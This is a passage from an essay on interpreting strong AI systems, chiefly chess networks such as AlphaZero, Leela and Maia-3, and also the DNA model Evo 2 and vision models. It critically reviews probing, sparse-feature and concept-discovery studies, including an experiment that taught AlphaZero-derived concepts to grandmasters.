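However, Monroe and colleagues looked for sparse features in a different network, Maia-3, which they had trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. The largest version predicts the player's move in 57.1% of test positions, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier program. But a network that imitates a club player well will tend to play like one, mistakes included. Its readable features are therefore evidence about a very good model of human chess, but not about whether superhuman chess is readable.

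*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies the policy of BT4, a newer Leela network, without search. In puzzle results from Leela Chess Zero, BT4's policy alone solved more hard puzzles than the 270-million-parameter network did by comparing the values of all legal moves, which is evidence that BT4 is strong. But in the paper's main example, White can give checkmate in one move, and BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Few strong players would miss that mate, although one position can't settle a network's rating.

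### Science models without a human benchmark

Nobody can fill in hidden amino acids, or predict a protein's shape or the effect of a changed DNA letter, from the raw sequence unaided. A model that does any of these well is superhuman only in the weak sense that a metal detector is. Comparing the model with experimental results and other software is more informative.

Whether Evo 2 is superhuman depends heavily on the task. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. To judge a variant, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the original and changed sequences. A much lower probability for the changed sequence suggests that the change is harmful.

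Evo 2 was tested on ClinVar, a database that classifies human genetic variants as disease-causing or benign. On 14,319 single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, two versions of Evo 2 came fourth and fifth, behind three models that are more specialised. On 34,761 single-letter changes outside coding regions, Evo 2 did better than the other models.

Brixi and colleagues also trained a classifier on Evo 2's activations to predict which variants disable BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It scored an AUROC of 0.94 on coding variants that were held back from training and had laboratory-measured effects. This means it ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the classifier is a kind of probe, so Evo 2's own predictions may not use the information that the classifier uses.

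Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses.

Evo 2 has an advantage over the chess networks for interpretability because its variant predictions come directly from the network, without an external search. Brixi and colleagues trained an SAE on its layer 26 activations, and an unfamiliar feature there could therefore reflect biology that nobody has described. Researchers would still need an ablation or steering experiment to show that the feature contributes to the good predictions.

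Researchers similarly test ESMFold, which uses ESM-2 to predict protein structures, by comparing its predictions with structures determined in laboratories and with the predictions of other software. If its predictions closely match the laboratory structures, researchers can change its activations to learn how an accurate program arrives at a structure.

Some of the SAE work on proteins uses far smaller models. The small ESM-2 that Simon and Zou studied has 8 million parameters, while the largest Evo 2 has 5,000 times as many. Readable features in the small model are good evidence that SAEs can work on material that people can't read unaided, but weak evidence about the most capable biology models, which may have learned patterns that the small one lacks the capacity to learn.

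### The cases side by side

| System | Task | Evidence of superiority | Part inspected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | Full program beat Stockfish | Network without search; policy rated 1777 | Program superhuman, policy probably below grandmaster level |
| Leela T82 | Chess | Leela engines have beaten Stockfish | One pass; policy rated 2268 | Engine superhuman, policy perhaps grandmaster level |
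| Leela BT4 | Chess | Same engine family; strong puzzle results | Policy network | Very strong, but not shown to be superhuman |
| 270-million-parameter network | Fast chess | 2895 against people, with some help from Stockfish | The network itself | About grandmaster level in ordinary chess |
| Maia-3 | Predicting human moves | 57.1% correct, a record among programs | The network itself | Not built for superhuman chess |
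| Leela Zero | Go | None for the network alone; KataGo's policy, from a stronger program, is near a top-100 European player | Network without search | Strong, but not shown to be superhuman |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | No human contest possible | The network itself | Does what nobody can do unaided, but is a very small model |
| ESMFold | Predicting protein structure | Comparison with laboratory structures and other software | The network itself | Does what nobody can do unaided |
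| Evo 2 | Predicting the effects of DNA variants | Ahead of other models on noncoding variants, fourth and fifth on coding ones | Activations at layer 26 | Does what nobody can do unaided; leads other software on some tasks |

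## Whether human concepts remain readable as skill grows

AlphaZero's training is a good test of Olah's curve because the same network design starts with random weights and ends up at the core of a superhuman program. If the curve is right, human concepts should become easier to read for much of training and perhaps harder near the end.

### Probing AlphaZero throughout its training

McGrath and colleagues trained an AlphaZero network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and probed the copies at each of the network's 20 layers. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation functions, which give separate scores for each side and each phase of the game. They wrote another 116 as simple rules, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, or whether the opponent could give checkmate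 if it were their turn.

McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 human games. For each graded concept, they trained the probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They used human games because AlphaZero's own games change as it improves. With a fixed set of positions, any change in a probe's score has to come from the network.

Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily find accidental patterns. To prevent this, they trained the probe to minimise

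mean squared error + λ Σ|*w*ᵢ|

where the *w*ᵢ are the probe's weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. They scored graded concepts with

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c* is the true value, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

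The untrained network served as a control, along with the raw input and random targets. Even random weights spread the input over many more numbers, which might make a concept easier to read without any learning. Scores for many concepts started low in the untrained network, stayed low until about training step 32,000, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results.

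| Concept | Readability in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout the network |
| Opponent can capture the queen | Rises over the early layers to a high score |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Number of own pawns on the same colour of square as one's only bishop | Low even at its peak |
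| Number of pieces one side has | High everywhere, including the raw input |

("Imbalance" compares combinations of pieces. For example, it rewards two bishops over a bishop and a knight.)

Most concepts became more readable as AlphaZero got stronger, which agrees with the rising part of Olah's curve, and a few later became less readable. Stockfish's threat score rose and then fell in readability. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

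The network may have kept the ordinary concept of material and moved away from Stockfish 8's particular version of it, which no grandmaster's judgement matches exactly either. This is a simpler explanation than the network developing concepts foreign to humans. McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for the position as well as the value of the pieces. When they probed for the plain difference in material between the two sides, it became more readable with depth.

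Some of the probe's errors came from a similar difference. In 12 of its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens because its search will play out the rest. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

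### Kramnik's assessment and the openings

Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. The copy from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material and lost all 100 games to the copy from step 32,000. By step 64,000 the main improvement was in king safety, and by step 128,000 AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

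Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and McGrath and colleagues paired copies of AlphaZero saved at different points in training and ran 1,000 games from each set of openings for each pair. The step-64,000 copy was stronger than the step-32,000 copy by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. For the next pair, the figures were 152 and 123. The differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small, and McGrath and colleagues treat them as circumstantial evidence.

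Human players tried a wider range of first moves over the centuries, while AlphaZero narrowed its range as it trained. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely. The entropy of first moves, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for humans and fell from 4.32 to about 2.86 bits for AlphaZero.

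Separate training runs also produced networks that preferred different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one of them, the Berlin defence, and the other two runs gave nearly as much to the other. McGrath and colleagues compared probe results on two runs and found them very similar, so it seems that networks can share most of their readable concepts and still choose different moves.

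### What the probes leave out

McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, to look for concepts beyond their list of 209. Like an SAE, it rewrites activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, or factors, with no negative weights. They used 36 factors per layer, displayed the weights on a chessboard for 50 random positions, and tried to work out what each factor represented.

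Some factors were easy to name. One group tracked diagonal moves. In the first layer it covered only moves of up to three squares, because each layer of this network passes information only between neighbouring squares. A factor in layer 3 counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square, and another seemed to mark good moves for the current player. But most factors in later layers remained unexplained. This may be because the number of factors was wrong, or because the later factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier ones. Together with the plateau in the probe scores, this suggests that the human concepts mainly describe the first half of the network.

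To see which concepts matter to the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output *v* from human concepts **c**:

*v̂* = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + *b*)

When **c** contained only the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen. When **c** contained six of Stockfish's scores instead, material mattered first, and king safety, mobility and threats became important from about step 32,000. This is roughly the order Kramnik saw in the games. Imbalance ended with a weight of almost zero, even though a probe could read it from the early layers.

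This evidence is still correlational, so the network may compute its value from something that merely accompanies these concepts. A researcher would normally test this by changing one concept and leaving the rest alone, but that is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook, removing the queen ends the threat to the queen but also puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the network's activations instead of the position, but warn that this may push the network into states where its later computations make no sense.

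Later work on Stockfish measured the use of concepts more directly. By then, Stockfish had adopted a small neural network for evaluating positions. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed this network and compared it with the hand-written evaluation. They found that the two score king safety differently.

In a follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network six times, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept, such as only one side having two bishops. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. The version trained without bishop-pair advantages was 21.7 Elo points weaker, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages was 10.0 points weaker. Probes read the two concepts about equally well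 from the normal network, so probe accuracy did not show that one contributed about twice as much to playing strength as the other.

Across all six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss of strength. The drop in accuracy in the network that had never seen the concept was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. Six concepts are too few to give these figures much weight, but the case of the bishops and knights shows that a high probe score doesn't establish that a concept is important.

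Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with behavioural tests in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine patterns. One was the bridge, in which two pieces can be joined in two ways, so the opponent can't keep them apart. They then built positions that the program could win only by using a given pattern.

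By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with "dead" cells, which a player should never fill because they can't affect the result. In about a quarter of these tests it wasted a move on one, presumably because a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already decided. The program's behaviour also began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the tree search finds a pattern first and the network then learns it, as one would expect when the network is trained to copy the search.

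### Whether deep layers become alien

The result for the 270-million-parameter chess network is more pessimistic. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six strategic concepts, drawn from an expert-labelled suite of 1,500 positions, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15 (chance is 50%). They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, represent it in ways alien to people.

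A rival explanation is that late layers discard information the final choice no longer needs, just as someone who has added up a bill can forget the individual prices. When McGrath and colleagues saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero, they considered both this explanation and the possibility that the information was still there in a form that linear probes can't read.

The design of the 270-million-parameter network makes it quite likely to discard information about human concepts. The network takes a description of the position followed by one candidate move, and estimates how good that move is. Two of Lomasov and colleagues' three probes read only the last token, from which the network produces this estimate. By the final layers, that token needs to contain little more than a score.

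In the early layers, the same token probably still carries the move itself, which may be enough to guess some of the labels. Three of the six concepts are about pawn play. If the move advances the g-pawn, a probe could label the position "advancement of f/g/h pawns" without the network representing any strategic idea. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the early accuracy comes from the input.

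The third probe reads all 79 tokens, and its accuracy also declines with depth. But even in the main results, its accuracy on ordinary chess was only 57% to 67%. It first combines all the tokens into one list of numbers, using a fixed weight for each place in the input, so it may lose information about which piece is on which square. A low score from this probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone from the model.

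Evidence from other networks also favours the discarding explanation. In AlphaZero, Stockfish's material and imbalance scores become harder to read in the later layers, while the threat of immediate checkmate keeps getting easier to read. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that probes read the same patterns best in the final layers when they were enough to win at once, and in the middle layers when they would only help later in the game. The immediate patterns may appear late because they involve more of the board and so take more layers to compute, but that would not explain why the long-term patterns become less readable after the middle layers.

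A result from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also fits poorly with the idea that early layers are human-like. In Leela, the preferences for Stockfish's concepts shift erratically from layer to layer up to layer 5 and settle only in layers 6 to 10. This doesn't directly refute Lomasov and colleagues, because a preference for a concept is different from readable information about it.

Pálsson and Björnsson showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network has tightly compressed. They trained an autoencoder to compress each position into 32 numbers and rebuild it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. Yet the rebuilt positions showed this almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must still have contained the information. A small neural network used as a probe detected it much better.

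To separate the two explanations, researchers could test what information the late layers still use. At layer 15, they would replace the last token's activations with a version rebuilt only from things people can name, such as the candidate move, its estimated score and any immediate threats. If the network's output barely changed, that token would contain little of importance that people can't name, and the discarding explanation would be correct for that token. If the output got much worse, the network would be using something missing from the list, which might be an alien concept or an ordinary one that nobody had thought to include.

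Success at layer 15 wouldn't guarantee success at other layers. The score is a familiar quantity, but the middle layers might compute it from unfamiliar ones, so researchers would have to repeat the test at each layer. They could also remove the information about a concept, such as knight outposts, at layer 5 and then at layer 15. If the network uses the concept and then discards it, only the removal at layer 5 should change the output.

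Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, where the shuffled back row makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the two last-token probes, which were trained only on ordinary chess.

| Concept | Sparse probe, ordinary chess | Sparse probe, Chess960 | Logistic probe, ordinary chess | Logistic probe, Chess960 |
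|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The paper describes a drop of 10 to 20%, but the drops in its own figures are smaller, ranging from 1 to 12 percentage points and averaging about 8. The third probe's drops are similar.

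Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary chess, so they may have learned clues that don't carry over to Chess960, such as the squares where knights usually stand. Training new probes on Chess960 alone gave mixed results, and 40 examples of a concept are very few for a probe with 1,024 activations as input.

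### Changing the skill of a single network

Comparing layers is an indirect way to study skill, since all the layers belong to the same player. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied the skill itself. Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, takes a player's rating as an input. Litman raised this input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, in a version with 23 million parameters, and left every weight unchanged. The network represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned vectors:

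**e**ₖ = γ **e**_weak + (1 − γ) **e**_strong, with γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

At each rating, Litman ablated each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

Σ ℓ *m*ℓ / Σ *m*ℓ

where *m*ℓ is the total effect of the heads in layer ℓ. For example, if layer 2 has an effect of 3 and layer 6 an effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average moves to 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

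Litman mostly studied forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average depth of the computation behind them increased at each of the 18 steps in rating, by 0.88 layers in total for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. The computation behind blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely, so the network's growing confidence in good moves can't explain the shift.

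One attention head in layer 2 of the network contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500.

This test of Olah's curve has the great advantage that the stronger and weaker players share the same size, training and weights. But Litman measured where the computation happens, not how well people can understand it. The two growing heads give mixed hints about that. The layer 5 head mostly connects squares a knight's move apart, which is easy to understand. The layer 7 head does something similar but more diffuse, and Litman finds it harder to explain.

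A more direct test would be to fit probes like those of McGrath and colleagues at each rating and see whether human concepts become easier to read as the rating rises. This could still test only the rising part of the curve, because a rating of 2500 is well within human range and Maia-3 learned to imitate people.

### Vision models as a test of the curve

The vision study by Colin and colleagues directly measured how well people understood each model's features, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. However, its six models differ in training as well as capability.

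Although the foundation models were harder to interpret, the results are more mixed for models with similar training. Of the two models trained on labelled images, the larger scored 86 on the task of locating features and the smaller scored 80. Among the foundation models, DINOv3 scored 80 and its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. Two pairs are thin evidence that interpretability rises with capability, but they suggest that training may matter more than capability. Colin and colleagues credit DINOv3's score to a training method that encourages features to respond to small regions of an image.

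Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which participants see examples of a feature and then choose which of two new images activates it. When the examples were replaced with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants could apparently rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models, so earlier comparisons of interpretability may partly reflect the flaw in the test.

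Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which they were worst at locating. This is a particular concern with superhuman models, because explanations of them are hard to check.

Colin and colleagues took all their features from each model's last internal layer. In AlphaZero, several human concepts are easiest to read in much earlier layers, and probes on the last layer would miss some of them. If vision models behave similarly, the foundation models might score better in their middle layers, and the ranking of the six models could change.

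## Finding AlphaZero concepts that people lacked and teaching them to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain most of the unlabelled factors in AlphaZero's later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those layers for concepts that chess players lack, then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players.

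They use *H* and *M* much as Pierucci and colleagues do, but for everything that people and the machine know, abilities as well as concepts. They think most interpretability research studies only the overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, which contains ideas such as king safety. Their example from *M* − *H*, which only the machine knows, is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move was strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

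A program can outplay people by calculating more, by reasoning in new ways with familiar knowledge, or by having knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues leave out the first and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. This makes *M* − *H* fairly broad. It includes an unfamiliar combination of familiar chess ideas, even one that a player could understand in a minute.

### From the search tree to a concept vector

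Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction **v** in the activations of one layer. A position with activations **z** has the score **v**ᵀ**z** for that concept, as in a linear probe.

Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's tree search instead. From a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected lines, which have lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero has a reason for its plan, something should be more present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They therefore look for the vector that solves

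minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ for every depth *t* ≤ *T*

where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, and minimising it keeps **v** sparse.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per position and both lines were two moves long:

| Depth | Preferred line | Rejected line | Scores with **v** = (0, 1) | Scores with **v** = (1, 0) |
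|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 against 2 | 2 against 1 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | 4 against 2 | 3 against 2 |

The vector (0, 1) fails because the rejected line scores higher at depth 1. The vector (1, 0) satisfies both inequalities. So does (2, 1), with scores of 5 against 4 and 10 against 6, but its entries add up to 3 instead of 1, and the method minimizes that sum. The inequality as printed also allows (0, 0), which gives every position a score of 0 and has the smallest sum. A working version has to exclude (0, 0), for example by requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 more at every depth. With that margin, (1, 0) is the best solution.

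Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line. The extra inequalities reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

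The method draws on the judgement of the full superhuman program. But finding a vector that satisfies the method's inequalities doesn't show that AlphaZero has a matching concept. The main layer studied has 16,384 numbers per position, and in a space that large some vector will nearly always satisfy even several hundred inequalities.

Schut and colleagues therefore checked the method on concepts with known labels. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess writer's article on Lichess, lists these as the presence of particular pieces, Stockfish's built-in concepts, strategic themes from a standard test suite, and openings. For each concept, the researchers used a set of positions with it and a set without it. The method found good vectors from relatively few examples.

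*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, also uses amplification, which steers the network by strengthening a concept's vector and can provide causal evidence. But neither of the two filters used to select new concepts includes such a test, so a vector can pass both without direct evidence that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

### The teachability filter

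Many of the candidate vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues test whether another network can learn from them.

For each candidate, they collect prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores the preferred line above a rejected one. They then need a student that plays reasonable chess but doesn't know the concept. For this they take the latest copy from AlphaZero's training that agrees with the final network on the best move in less than 20% of the concept's test positions. They train the student on some of the prototypes by minimising

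Σ KL(πₜ(*x*), πₛ(*x*))

where πₜ and πₛ are the move probabilities of the teacher and the student in position *x*, and KL measures how far apart they are. Finally, they count how often the two networks choose the same move in prototypes that the student hasn't seen.

Any student might improve by copying a stronger player. To control for this, a second student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also using the teacher's probabilities as the answers. In the results Schut and colleagues show, for a student taken from training step 16,000, prototypes worked better than random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the concept's positions as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training.

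The student taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student taught with random positions did. This weakens the claim that it learned one particular concept, because the prototypes may just be more instructive. This is plausible because Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where the final AlphaZero and a version 75 Elo points weaker choose different moves. A stricter control would draw the random positions used for teaching from that same set.

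The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### The novelty filter

A useful concept may still be one that players already know. The disagreement between the two versions of AlphaZero makes this less likely, because a concept that separates them probably appeared late in training. Even a late concept may be familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues also compare AlphaZero's games with games by grandmasters.

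They run positions from both sources through AlphaZero's network and find the main directions along which the activations vary in each set. They then try to rebuild the concept vector **v** from the first *k* human directions, **u**ᵢʰ, and separately from the first *k* AlphaZero directions, **u**ᵢᵃ. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min_β ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ **u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ **u**ᵢᵃ‖²

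If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.05. A concept passes if its score is positive for every *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Requiring only a positive score is a lenient test, since the human directions may rebuild the vector almost as well. AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage because the vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's own games. Researchers could measure this advantage by extracting vectors for known concepts, such as king safety, from the same games. If many of those also passed the filter, passing would be poor evidence that a concept is new.

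Schut and colleagues also give more general evidence that *M* − *H* isn't empty. They used 17,184 positions to calculate the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations cover.

| Source of positions | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
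| Largest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 belongs to the part that produces move probabilities. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 (about 5%) more directions than the human games do, so at least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's games must lie outside the space that the human games cover.

These directions may not be concepts. Rank counts a direction even if the activations barely vary along it, and AlphaZero's games may reach unusual positions that require only ordinary ideas. Schut and colleagues reply that the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, so more varied positions can't explain the difference. But the input rank mostly reflects which individual facts about the board vary, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Two sets of positions can have nearly the same input rank but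 differ greatly in how those facts combine, and the later layers respond to combinations. The rank difference is therefore only slight evidence of new concepts.

Both comparisons also rely on games as evidence of what people know, but a grandmaster may know an idea and rarely use it, because it seldom comes up or is too risky against a human opponent.

### A queen move away from the attack

In one prototype of a concept that passed the filters, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to the first row so that the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

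They describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. To learn more about another concept, they graphed its links to known ones. They found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but say it's still unclear what the concept's examples have in common for AlphaZero.

Schut and colleagues therefore made much more progress in finding candidate concepts than in interpreting them. They could still try to teach the concepts, because chess players are used to learning from sets of puzzles that share a theme.

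### The study with four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the four participants, all current or former world champions, as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't reveal who got which score. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set.

In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to find the best move in about four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw any labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

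| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes here are calculated from the counts. For grandmaster 4, Schut and colleagues report an improvement of 6 points, which doesn't match 7 out of 15. It would match 7 out of 16, or 44%, the figure in the preprint.

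The grandmasters' comments suggest that they valued the ideas and found them hard. They called moves "clever", "something new" and "not natural". One described a position as "very complicated". After seeing AlphaZero's solution, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The only difference in the resulting position is the pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king. In one later line, White gives up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually worth six together. White comes out better if the pawn is on h6 but is losing if it is still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

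### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

All four grandmasters improved, but all four would improve by chance one time in 16 if improving and getting worse were equally likely. Five of the eleven additional correct answers came from grandmaster 1, who started at zero and couldn't have got worse.

Schut and colleagues also analyse the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That error seems too small for the published counts. The gains must add up to 11, and the pattern with the least spread is five concepts with a gain of 2, three with a gain of 1, three with no change and two with a loss of 1. Even that pattern has a standard error of about 0.32, which puts the gain less than three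 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but the calculation treats the concepts as independent, although the scores come from only four people.

If the improvement is real, it could have causes other than learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, so neither set should be systematically harder. But with about four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder by chance.

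Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practiced without the lesson. All four grandmasters had the lesson, so the study can't show how well they would have done after only solving a first batch of puzzles. It also can't rule out that the lesson taught them to distrust natural moves. Someone who has just seen AlphaZero reject the obvious move in a dozen positions has good reason to look for a strange one in the next dozen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players are harder to prime because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That's plausible, but the grandmasters missed three quarters of the first puzzles despite that habit.

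*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another objection. Players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, they may know how to provoke a pawn move but fail to see the queen sacrifice that justifies it. The grandmasters' mistakes would then come from weaker calculation, which Schut and colleagues meant to exclude from superhuman knowledge. This could explain the low scores before the lesson, but it explains the improvement less well, since players at this level are unlikely to become much better at calculating in one study.

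The test of the student networks had a control that the test of the grandmasters lacked. Grandmasters could also be tested on puzzles about a concept that the lesson left out. If they improved just as much on those puzzles, the lesson had taught them AlphaZero's general style, or to distrust natural moves. A larger gain on the concepts in the lesson would be good evidence that they learned those concepts.

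Researchers could also teach another group of players using surprising AlphaZero moves chosen without concept vectors. This comparison matters for interpretability because the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which were chosen with the help of AlphaZero's activations. Only such a comparison would show whether using the activations made the lesson better than ordinary study with a strong engine.

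The measure is also less direct than the one Kim and colleagues propose, in which a person predicts the concept's value in new positions. A grandmaster can find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, or recognise the concept and then miscalculate.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They also note that their method finds only sparse, linear concepts and looks for a single concept behind each plan, though a plan may involve several. They add that the grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, and might have learned more had they been able to play their own moves against AlphaZero and see why it did not choose them.

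No replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Lomasov and colleagues cite the study as closely related work, but they probed a different network for concepts that people already have. The puzzles from the human study are public, so other researchers could repeat the lessons with a control group. DeepMind keeps AlphaZero's code and games private, so they can't easily repeat the search for concepts, but they could try the method on Leela.

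### Concepts that the filters would miss

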